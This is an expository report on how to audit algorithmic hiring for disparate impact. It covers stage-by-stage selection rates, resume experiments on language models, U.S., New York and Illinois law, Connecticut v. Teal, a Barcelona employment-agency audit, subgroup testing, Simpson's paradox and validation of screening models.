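The auditor can learn more by counting the applicants who remain after the screening model, before the interviews. At that stage, 45% of group 1 and 34% of group 2 remain. The ratio is again 0.76, because the interviewers treated the two groups alike, but z is now 5.0 and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.84. The disparity was already in the employer's records before the interviews, when far more people were left to count. An employer that looked only at its final hires might decide that the disparity was luck.

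The model's ratio was exactly 0.80, so it would have fallen below four-fifths if one fewer person from group 2 had passed the model. Because one person can change the result, a report that gives the counts, the ratio and the interval is more useful than one that gives only a pass or a fail.

If the interviewers could see the model's scores, the figures for each stage still show how many people left there, but not how much of the gap that stage caused.

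### Real applicants and invented resumes

Many researchers test hiring models with pairs of invented resumes that differ only in a name or another clue to race or sex. These paired tests measure something different from audits of real outcomes, and each method can miss problems that the other finds.

A paired test that changes only the name misses proxies such as career breaks. If 95% of male applicants and 72% of female applicants have no career break, and a model rejects everyone who has one, the impact ratio is 0.76, but the paired test shows no gap.

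Conversely, a model might give extra points for men's names while the women who apply have better qualifications. If these effects cancel out, men and women pass at the same rate, so the records of real applicants would show no disparity. A paired test would still show that the model treats equally qualified men and women differently.

Real outcomes also reflect the cutoff, the recruiters' decisions and any assessment that isn't a resume. Changing a name can't test a model that scores online games. However, an employer can run a paired test before the model has rejected anyone, and without knowing any applicant's race or sex. It is well suited to finding disparate treatment, but it cannot prove a disparate impact by itself.

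### What resume experiments have found

An, Huang and colleagues tested several widely used language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers describe the study as a randomised experiment. The models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications as other candidates. The study used about 361,000 resumes. Kim and Eisler cite it as evidence that group figures are stable, and report that it ran 500 iterations.

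The result for Black men is a reason to calculate selection rates for combinations of race and sex. If a model lowered Black men's scores and raised Black women's by the same amount, a comparison of Black and white candidates could show no difference.

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, their comparison of 14 models, Gao, Jiang and Yan took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

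Only pairs with different answers provide evidence about the effect of a name. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It said yes to only the white candidate in 953 of them and to only the Black candidate in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen.

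No later model significantly favoured white candidates. The largest gap in the other direction was 3.01 points, from a small Llama model Meta released in 2024. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues took two precautions that apply equally to audits of real applicants. The four pairs for one advertisement are not independent, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements instead of individual pairs. They also corrected for the number of models tested, since running 14 tests makes at least one false alarm more likely. Two of the smaller racial gaps were no longer significant after this correction.

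They set each model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero so that it would give the same answer every time, and they did not repeat runs to measure random variation. This reduces random variation in the comparison of names. But a model behaves differently at a higher temperature, so if an employer uses one, its auditor would have to run each resume many times at that setting.

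An auditor also has to convert a gap in percentage points into an impact ratio before applying the four-fifths rule. A two-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.97 if the favoured group's selection rate is 60%, and 0.67 if it is 6%.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile on gender. Both tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, but An and colleagues reported that the models they tested favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. The task may partly explain the difference, because a model can behave differently when asked for a score than when asked for a yes or no.

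Other research supports that suspicion. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) followed a plan published in advance to test models on hiring, lending and medical decisions, using applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had about as large an effect as changing the names.

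In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and that the pattern held across several variations of the experiment. But an employer can't assume its own system behaves the same way, so its audit should use its own instructions and job descriptions, and the form of answer its recruiters receive.

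### The Uniform Guidelines: the total first

Besides the four-fifths rule, the Uniform Guidelines set an order for an audit. Under section 1607.4C of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer first checks whether the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparate impact. If it does, the employer should evaluate the individual components. If it does not, the federal agencies will usually not expect the employer to evaluate them.

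Under exceptions in the Guidelines, the agencies may still examine a component if it helps to continue a pattern of job assignments that past discrimination created. They may also examine a component if courts have already found that kind of requirement unrelated to similar jobs, as with height or weight requirements and rules against arrest records. In other unusual circumstances, they may also ask for component figures.

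In the three-stage example, the overall ratio of 0.76 would lead the employer to check each component. The components' ratios are 0.94, 0.80 and 1.00, which all satisfy the four-fifths rule. But under section 1607.4D, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. A screening model that passes half of one group and 40% of the other, with a z of 4.2, is a strong candidate for such a finding.

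The overall check describes how the agencies would use their discretion, and under *Teal* it is not a defence in court. Now that the EEOC has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, most of the remaining plaintiffs are people who were never bound by the agencies' policy. An employer whose overall results are balanced should therefore still calculate the results for each stage.

The record-keeping rules also start with the overall process and then turn to its components. Under section 1607.15A of the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the applicable workforce. An employer needs records on individual components only if the overall process has an adverse impact. However, it should continue to keep them while it has made too few selections to tell (Code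 of Federal Regulations, 2016, section 1607.15A).

With this order, an employer has to save data on each stage from the start, because it learns the overall result at the end of the year and can't go back to record who failed each stage. Saving that data was a burden when clerks kept paper files, and the Guidelines let employers with many applicants keep only an adequate sample. An applicant-tracking system can usually keep everything.

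Section 1607.4D also sensibly allows an employer to look at a longer period, or at the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere, when the figures indicate an adverse impact but are too small to be reliable. In the example, a few more months of hiring might have settled the question, since about 1,160 applicants from each group would have been enough to make the overall gap significant if the selection rates had stayed the same.

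Under the Guidelines, the agencies may infer that a selection process has an adverse impact if the employer keeps no data and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market.

The EEOC's proposal to rescind these rules has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion rejected the Guidelines' approach. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited.

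In July, the EEOC (2026) published a separate proposal to end the EEO-1 workforce reports. The Guidelines use racial categories consistent with those reports. If the reports ended, an employer could still use the same categories for its own audits, but it would lose one routine reason to collect the data.

### New York City's Local Law 144: the tool alone

New York City regulates the tool instead. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which began enforcing the law in July 2023, explains these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

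The audit reports an impact ratio for each race and sex category and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law does not cover age or disability.

As Galdón-Clavell points out, it also does not require anyone to test the rest of the hiring pipeline. If the employer in the three-stage example used a covered tool for its second stage, the published audit would show a ratio of 0.80 but leave out the knockout questions and the overall ratio of 0.76.

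New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment. A score that recruiters treat as one consideration among several may therefore fall outside the law, even if seeing it leads them to reject more women.

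For tools that produce scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the full sample's median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this measure can differ greatly from the tool's effect in use. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and group 2's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 2 score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer sets a cutoff that passes 10% of group 1, only 6.9% of group 2 pass, and the ratio is 0.69.

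The figures an employer publishes may not come from its own data. An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and may use test data when there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores couldn't show how the real tool affects anyone.

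Annual audits could reveal changes over time, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether the tool or the applicants had caused a change in the ratios.

### Compliance with the city's law

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for published audits and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law. Some may not hire in the city, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study named for this problem, concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law reduces discrimination.

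Published results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. In the 13 audit reports in the earlier study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios spread across them would leave many reports with at least one. Small groups can also produce low ratios by chance.

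Missing data makes even the good results uncertain. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Even when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, 28% could have been.

The city has done little to check whether employers comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

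The department has agreed to most of the changes the Comptroller recommended, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The law remains in force, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council that the tool must have been audited within a year of its use. Stricter enforcement would therefore produce more audits of tools, but not audits of whole hiring processes.

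### State laws

Two states have recently changed their discrimination laws in ways that affect hiring software, but neither change requires employers to test the whole hiring process. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use artificial intelligence in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer may need an audit to find out whether its system discriminates, but the notice itself does not include selection rates.

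New York State added disparate impact liability to its Human Rights Law in 2025. The law firm Jackson Lewis describes the amendment as a state-level route for claims that workers could previously have taken to the EEOC. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the employer must prove business necessity, as under Title VII, and must also show that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

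An employer in New York City can therefore satisfy Local Law 144 and still lose a state claim. In the three-stage example, the city would require the employer to publish the model's ratio of 0.80. A rejected applicant could still sue under state law over the knockout questions, which the audit required by the city would not have covered.

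## What an overall figure can hide

An audit of the whole process can also miss a disparity. One stage may reject far more people from one group, and a later stage may make up the difference, so that both groups receive offers at the same rate. This happened in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which established that a balanced final result is no defence.

### The test in *Connecticut v. Teal*

Winnie Teal, Rose Walker, Edith Latney and Grace Clark were Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department. Each had worked as a provisional supervisor for almost two years. To keep the job permanently, they first had to pass a written test.

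According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, 329 people took the test in December 1978, including 48 Black and 259 white candidates. Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average, and the state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the disparity. Even so, 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. All four employees failed and sued in April 1979.

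More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority. The Court of Appeals believed that the state had also used an affirmative-action programme to promote enough minority candidates, but the state disputed this.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
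|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | About 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promotion of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of about 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence, and the trial court agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the defence five to four. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The 11 Black employees who were promoted did not include Teal or anyone else who had failed the test. In Brennan's view, each candidate had a right to compete on criteria related to the job, and the state could not satisfy that right by treating other Black candidates well.

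The ruling did not make the test unlawful, because the state could still try to prove that it measured skills a supervisor needed. Brennan also accepted that a balanced workforce can be relevant in a disparate-treatment case, because it may help show that the employer did not intend to discriminate.

### The dissent

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused the purpose of Title VII with the method of proving a claim. The law protects individuals, but a disparate-impact plaintiff proves her case with figures about a group. Powell argued that an employer should be able to reply with group figures too, and that there could be no disparate impact if the group as a whole had done well.

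His argument has some force, since Teal could not have sued over her own score if Black and white candidates had passed at the same rate. But the pass rates measure the effect of the test alone. The promotion rates also reflect everything the state did afterwards, so even favourable promotion rates cannot show that the test was harmless.

Powell was more persuasive about how employers might respond. In a footnote, he pointed out that an employer could stop requiring candidates to pass a test and instead combine their scores with other factors in a single decision. He thought that even under the majority's reasoning, this process would have no disparate impact unless the final decisions did. If Connecticut had done this and promoted Black candidates at the white rate of 13.5%, it would have promoted six or seven of them instead of 11, and Teal's claim would have failed.

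Boston's police department later used a process of this kind. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a written exam counted for 80% of a candidate's score, and a rating of education and experience counted for the other 20%. The city promoted officers in order of total score. Because nobody had to pass the written exam separately, the parties measured disparate impact by comparing promotion rates.

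Combining scores can help candidates as well as employers. An applicant who has done a job well for two years can offset a poor test result with that record. Connecticut's pass mark did not allow this.

### Balanced totals and the 1991 exception

The 1991 exception and the rule in *Teal* both help plaintiffs, but they require opposite kinds of proof. Under the exception, an unequal overall result can help prove a plaintiff's case if the plaintiff shows that nobody can separate the elements of the process. *Teal* requires the plaintiff to identify a distinct barrier within the process, and the claim can then succeed even if the overall result is equal.

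This asymmetry does not apply when the challenged practice is the screening model and its cutoff, because their selection rates measure that practice directly. Equal rates then mean that the practice has no disparate impact, so the employer does not need a bottom-line defence.

Suppose a model passes 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. It passes only 15 of the 300 women who have a career break, but 185 of the 700 who don't. A woman with a career break is much less likely to pass than other women, but she cannot show that the model as a whole disadvantages women. She would have to challenge the penalty for career breaks as a separate practice and show that it excludes more women than men.

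She would then be arguing that the penalty can be separated from the rest of the model, while the exception applies only when the parts cannot be separated. *Teal* would help her if the employer automatically rejected everyone with a break, because that rule is a barrier like Connecticut's test. If the break only lowers a score, the employer could reply with Powell's footnote. A plaintiff therefore needs to see the model's results before deciding whether to argue that its parts can be separated.

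### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, and found equal results overall but unequal results at individual stages. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer then interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire.

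The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages, looked for risks at each, and compared groups wherever the agency had kept records. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Those percentages are women's shares of two groups, not selection rates. If men made up the rest of both groups, the shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The shortlisting figures are selection rates, and some were much less equal.

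| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 0.99 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 0.97 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women had the higher rate in the first and fourth rows. Chance would produce gaps as large as those for mid-salary, high-salary and full-time jobs less than one time in a thousand.

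Equal numbers of hires can also hide differences in the jobs. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for the vacancies matched to women and €17,639 for those matched to men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, so differences in sector do not fully explain the gap.

A selection rate also leaves out people who never enter the process. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained none of them. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records while preparing the data.

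### The limits of the Barcelona comparison

Galdón-Clavell presents these gaps as disparities that an overall figure concealed. The overall hiring figure did conceal them, but the comparison moves both from hiring to shortlisting and from all jobs to particular types of job. An overall shortlisting figure would also have revealed a problem, at least at first. Across all vacancies, the shortlisting gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, though it had fallen below 1.3 points by 2022.

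The hiring total is also weak evidence of equality. The agency did not systematically collect results after the shortlist, and it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries to employers. It therefore probably recorded few hires, and a significance test based on few hires can easily miss a real gap.

The shortlisting data lacked gender for 24% of the records and included nothing about candidates' skills or experience. The three salary bands also apparently leave out many vacancies, since men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% was higher than their rate in any band. If the bands covered every vacancy, the overall rate would be an average of the three and could not exceed the highest.

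Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts rather than candidates choose the matches. But analysts may consider what candidates say they want, and the audit acknowledges elsewhere that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts. The figures show that the agency shortlisted women less often for these jobs, but they do not show the reason.

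### Searching many subgroups

The audit compared people by sex, age, education and origin, and compared jobs by sector, salary and contract. With so many comparisons, some gaps will appear by luck. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Galdón-Clavell doesn't report using one. The mid-salary and full-time results would still be significant after a correction for 50 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. However, the same person can appear in many entries, so the usual calculation makes the results look more certain than they are. False alarms are more likely among the four of 20 sectors where women's share fell significantly between matching and shortlisting.

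Rates for small subgroups are also hard to interpret. The agency shortlisted 3.51% of entries for non-binary candidates, less than a third of the rate for men. But there were only 285 such entries, so the percentage represents ten shortlistings. Galdón-Clavell rightly treats the result as an indication to be tested with more data.

American courts have faced the same problem in age cases, where a plaintiff can draw the line between groups at almost any age. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), employees over 50 challenged a round of layoffs at a maker of car windows. The company replied that employees over 40, the group the age statute protects, had done well as a whole. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered this the bottom-line defence from *Teal* and rejected it.

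Suppose a company has 100 employees under 40, 100 in their forties and 100 aged 50 or over. It dismisses 10 from the youngest group, 4 from the middle group and 16 from the oldest. The dismissal rate is 10% both for employees under 40 and for those aged 40 or over, so the standard comparison shows no gap. But the company dismisses 16% of those aged 50 or over and only 7% of everyone younger, a difference with a z-score of about 2.4.

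An employer could fairly ask how many age limits the plaintiffs had tried before choosing 50. In *Karlo*, the company's expert counted five age groups and divided the significance threshold by five, to 1%, which made the plaintiffs' results no longer significant. The trial judge excluded their statistics, calling them "data-snooping, plain and simple." The example above would also miss the 1% threshold, because chance would produce a gap that large about 1.4% of the time.

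The Third Circuit disagreed that a missing correction was enough to exclude the evidence, and sent the question back. The plaintiffs' expert had replied that he tested a few logical age limits and nearly all gave significant results. That is a good answer if it is accurate, since a false alarm is unlikely to recur at most of the limits, but it is incomplete because the groups overlap and the same dismissals of older employees count in each.

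Three other federal appeals courts have refused to allow claims based on such subgroups. One of them, the Eighth Circuit, feared that employers would have to seek equal results for an almost infinite number of age groups. The risk is real, but *Wards Cove* and the employer's easier defence in age cases limit such claims. An auditor can reduce the risk further by listing the subgroups before looking at the results.

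### Pooling different jobs

In the example of the university and the retailer, pooling created a gap that neither employer had. Combining several jobs into one total can also hide a gap that exists in every job, as in the following figures for one employer.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 104 of 200 (52%) | 312 of 800 (39%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 256 of 800 (32%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 0.75 |
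| Both | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, and both gaps are statistically significant, yet men and women have the same overall selection rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because most women applied for the warehouse job, which accepts a larger share of its applicants, and most men applied for the office job.

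A group's overall selection rate is an average of its rates for each job, weighted by the share of the group that applied for each:

men: 0.2 × 52% + 0.8 × 32% = 36%

women: 0.8 × 39% + 0.2 × 24% = 36%

If the employer instead selected women at the same rates as men, 52% in the warehouse and 32% in the office, women's overall rate would rise to 48% and men's would stay at 36%. The pooled impact ratio would be 0.75, this time against men, even though the employer would favour neither sex in either job.

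An analyst can correct for this by giving men and women the same weights. Each job attracted half of all the applicants, so each job gets a weight of one half. The overall rates become 42% for men and 31.5% for women, and the ratio is 0.75 again. This correction assumes that the employer did not influence who applied for which job. If recruiters steered women away from the office, part of the harm occurred before anyone applied, and a comparison within each job would leave it out. The expert in the District of Columbia layoffs made a similar mistake when he compared employees only within each job category.

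The best argument for pooling is that small groups rarely produce statistically significant results. According to DCI Consulting (2014), a firm that advises employers, the judge in the trial court's *Lopez* decision gave little weight to several impact ratios below four-fifths because the samples were too small. He also refused to pool the results, because he doubted that applicants in different cities were similar and thought that combining years might count the same people twice.

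Boston had enough candidates to make pooling unnecessary. Figures from the First Circuit show that in 2005 the city promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates and 57 of 401 others. In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of 291 others. Each year's gap has a z-score of about 4. A small town that promotes two sergeants a year could never produce such evidence in a single year, so a strict refusal to combine years would protect the town however it chose its sergeants. Comparing candidates within each town and year, then combining the differences, would avoid Simpson's paradox but would not resolve the judge's concern about people who sat the exam twice.

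### One vendor and hundreds of positions

Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics data to compare pooled and separate results for real screening models. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had previously published pooled figures and reached the same conclusion.

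Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions.

Because the researchers had run hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. With a limit of 5%, 82 positions (10.6%) remained significant, and about four of those might be false alarms. These 82 positions received 26% of applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as they recommended the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications would have passed.

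The pooled ratio looked acceptable because most applications from Black people went to other positions, where the gaps were smaller, not significant, or absent. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. The average ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

The method could exaggerate the number of positions with an adverse impact. At each position, the researchers used the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison, and a small group can have the highest rate by luck. But using the same method, they found an adverse impact on white applicants at only four of 877 positions, so such luck probably explains little of the result for Black applicants.

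The data have other limits. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, and more than half listed no country, so Title VII may not apply to many of these positions. The researchers did not know whom the employers hired. Their figures measure a barrier like Connecticut's test only where the employer rejected everyone without a recommendation.

Pymetrics had tried to remove disparities from each model before using it. The results for individual positions suggest that disparities sometimes remained among actual applicants. An employer would not have seen the problem in a vendor's pooled figure, which New York City accepts in an audit.

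### Rejection by the same model everywhere

Even separate figures for every job cannot show whether the same people are rejected each time. Suppose 100 people each apply to five employers, and every employer rejects 40 of them. If the employers decide independently, about one person will receive five rejections, because 0.4⁵ is about 1%. If all five use the same model and cutoff, they will all reject the same 40 people. Each employer's selection rate is 60% in both cases, and the impact ratios can be the same too.

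The pymetrics results fell between these extremes. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If ten independent decisions each had that chance of rejection, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful estimate using the rejection rate at each position, and again found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

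Most of these applicants were scored by different models, but pymetrics reused their game results, and the models often gave high scores to similar traits. Playing the games badly once could therefore hurt a person's applications for almost a year.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected repeatedly about as often as they would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the shared vendor.

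The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Five recruiters working separately might all reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much using a mix of vendors would reduce the clustering.

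Their simulation shows more about how an applicant could avoid being rejected everywhere. They ran 939 people's game results through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. But people do not apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones that person had chosen, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, whereas they would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

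*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a philosophical argument for why a hiring test used by every employer could be unfair even if every group passes at the same rate. The argument builds on legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it is close to an absolute bar, whether or not the test is justified. Any test will misjudge some people, and if every employer uses the same one, those people have nowhere else to show what they can do.

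An employer could answer that it has no duty to choose a worse test just because its competitors use the best one. Jain and colleagues have a stronger case against a market that relies on one test than against any single employer in it. Title VII does not resolve the matter, because being rejected repeatedly is not a disparity based on race or sex.

Repeated rejection also affects how a court should read evidence like Derek Mobley's. A hundred rejections by similar models may be closer to one repeated result than to the hundred separate pieces of evidence that independent employers would provide. A record of such rejections could show that a vendor's tools had a consistent effect on him, but not that the effect was connected to his race or age.

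### What each level of measurement can establish

Each level of measurement can support a different conclusion.

| What the analyst measures | What the result can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Applications pooled across jobs or employers | Whether groups had different success rates overall | Gaps within particular jobs, or the absence of any |
| One job, from application to offer | Whether the whole process selected one group less often | A harmful stage that a later stage offset |
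| One stage of that process | Whether a particular barrier excluded one group more often | Small gaps that accumulate over several stages |
| A subgroup, such as women over 45 | Whether a disparity is concentrated among certain people | Real gaps in groups too small to test |
| One person's results at many employers | Whether the same person keeps failing | Whether the reason is connected to a protected group |

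An employer can measure its own jobs, stages and subgroups, but usually only a vendor can follow one person across many employers.

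## Justifying, replacing or repairing a model judged as a whole

Proving a disparity is only the first step of a plaintiff's claim. She and the employer can still dispute whether business necessity justifies the model and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If she wins, the court has to decide what the employer must change, even when nobody can say which part of the model caused the disparity.

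### What the employer has to justify

The employer must justify the practice that the plaintiff challenged. If she challenged a model together with its cutoff, the employer has to show that people who reach the cutoff are likely to do the job better than people who don't. It does not have to justify each feature separately, just as an employer that uses an arithmetic test does not have to justify each question.

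An employer needs to defend its choice of target separately from the model's accuracy, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Suppose a call centre trains a model to predict who will stay for two years. Keeping staff saves money on training, but some people who stay may handle calls badly. The call centre would have to show why length of service matters for the job before it could rely on the model's accuracy.

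When a plaintiff uses the 1991 exception, the employer may have to justify more. In the earlier example, recruiters who saw a model's scores produced a much larger gap between men and women than the model did alone. A study of the scores would justify only the model, so the employer would also need evidence that recruiters who saw the scores chose better workers.

### Criterion validation

The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is valid. Content validity means that the procedure samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that it measures a trait that matters for the job, such as spatial reasoning. Criterion validity means that scores predict performance. Developers of screening models usually rely on criterion validity, because training a model already involves finding features that predict an outcome.

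In a criterion study, an analyst compares employees' scores with a measure of their performance and calculates the correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is an employee's score, yᵢ is that employee's performance, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means scores and performance have no straight-line relationship. Under the Guidelines, a correlation is generally acceptable if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

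With n employees, a correlation r is statistically significant roughly when r√n exceeds 1.96. A company with 10,000 employees can meet the standard with a correlation of 0.02, which means the scores account for r², or 0.04%, of the variation in performance. Courts do not have to accept such weak evidence. In 1980 the Fifth Circuit considered a correlation that was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

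A strong correlation can also mislead. A flexible model can memorise the employees it learned from, so the analyst should test the model on people whose records the developer did not use. An employer also knows only how the people it hired performed. If it has always rejected applicants without a degree, its records cannot show how well they would have performed.

### The demand for an explanation

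Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, argue that correlation should not be enough to justify a model that has a disparate impact. They make the argument through an imaginary court opinion from Zootopia, a state of talking animals where American federal law applies and species counts as race.

Zootopia's police department trained a model on thousands of facts about its officers, including their credit scores and favourite songs. The model was trained to predict a performance index that combined solved cases, supervisors' ratings, civilian complaints and an exam. The developer removed species from the data. The department had previously hired carnivores and herbivores in proportion to their applications, but with the model it hired almost only carnivores.

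Four officers represent the whole data set.

| Officer | Diet | Model score | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The correlation between score and performance is 0.45, which many employers would consider good. Yet the model gives both herbivores 100 and both carnivores 150, so its scores contain no information beyond diet. Charles performs better than Bert but scores 50 points lower. Hiring only carnivores would be disparate treatment, even though they perform better on average in these data. The model may apply the same policy indirectly, for example by using home addresses.

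The imaginary court therefore requires the department to show why the model predicts performance. The department could identify the features with the most weight and explain, with evidence, how they affect police work. A fast 100-metre time is easy to explain, because speed helps an officer catch suspects. A favourite song would need a longer explanation, perhaps with evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more. The court puts this burden on the department because the department controls the model and the data. The department may keep the model secret, but then it cannot rely on the model's accuracy in its defence.

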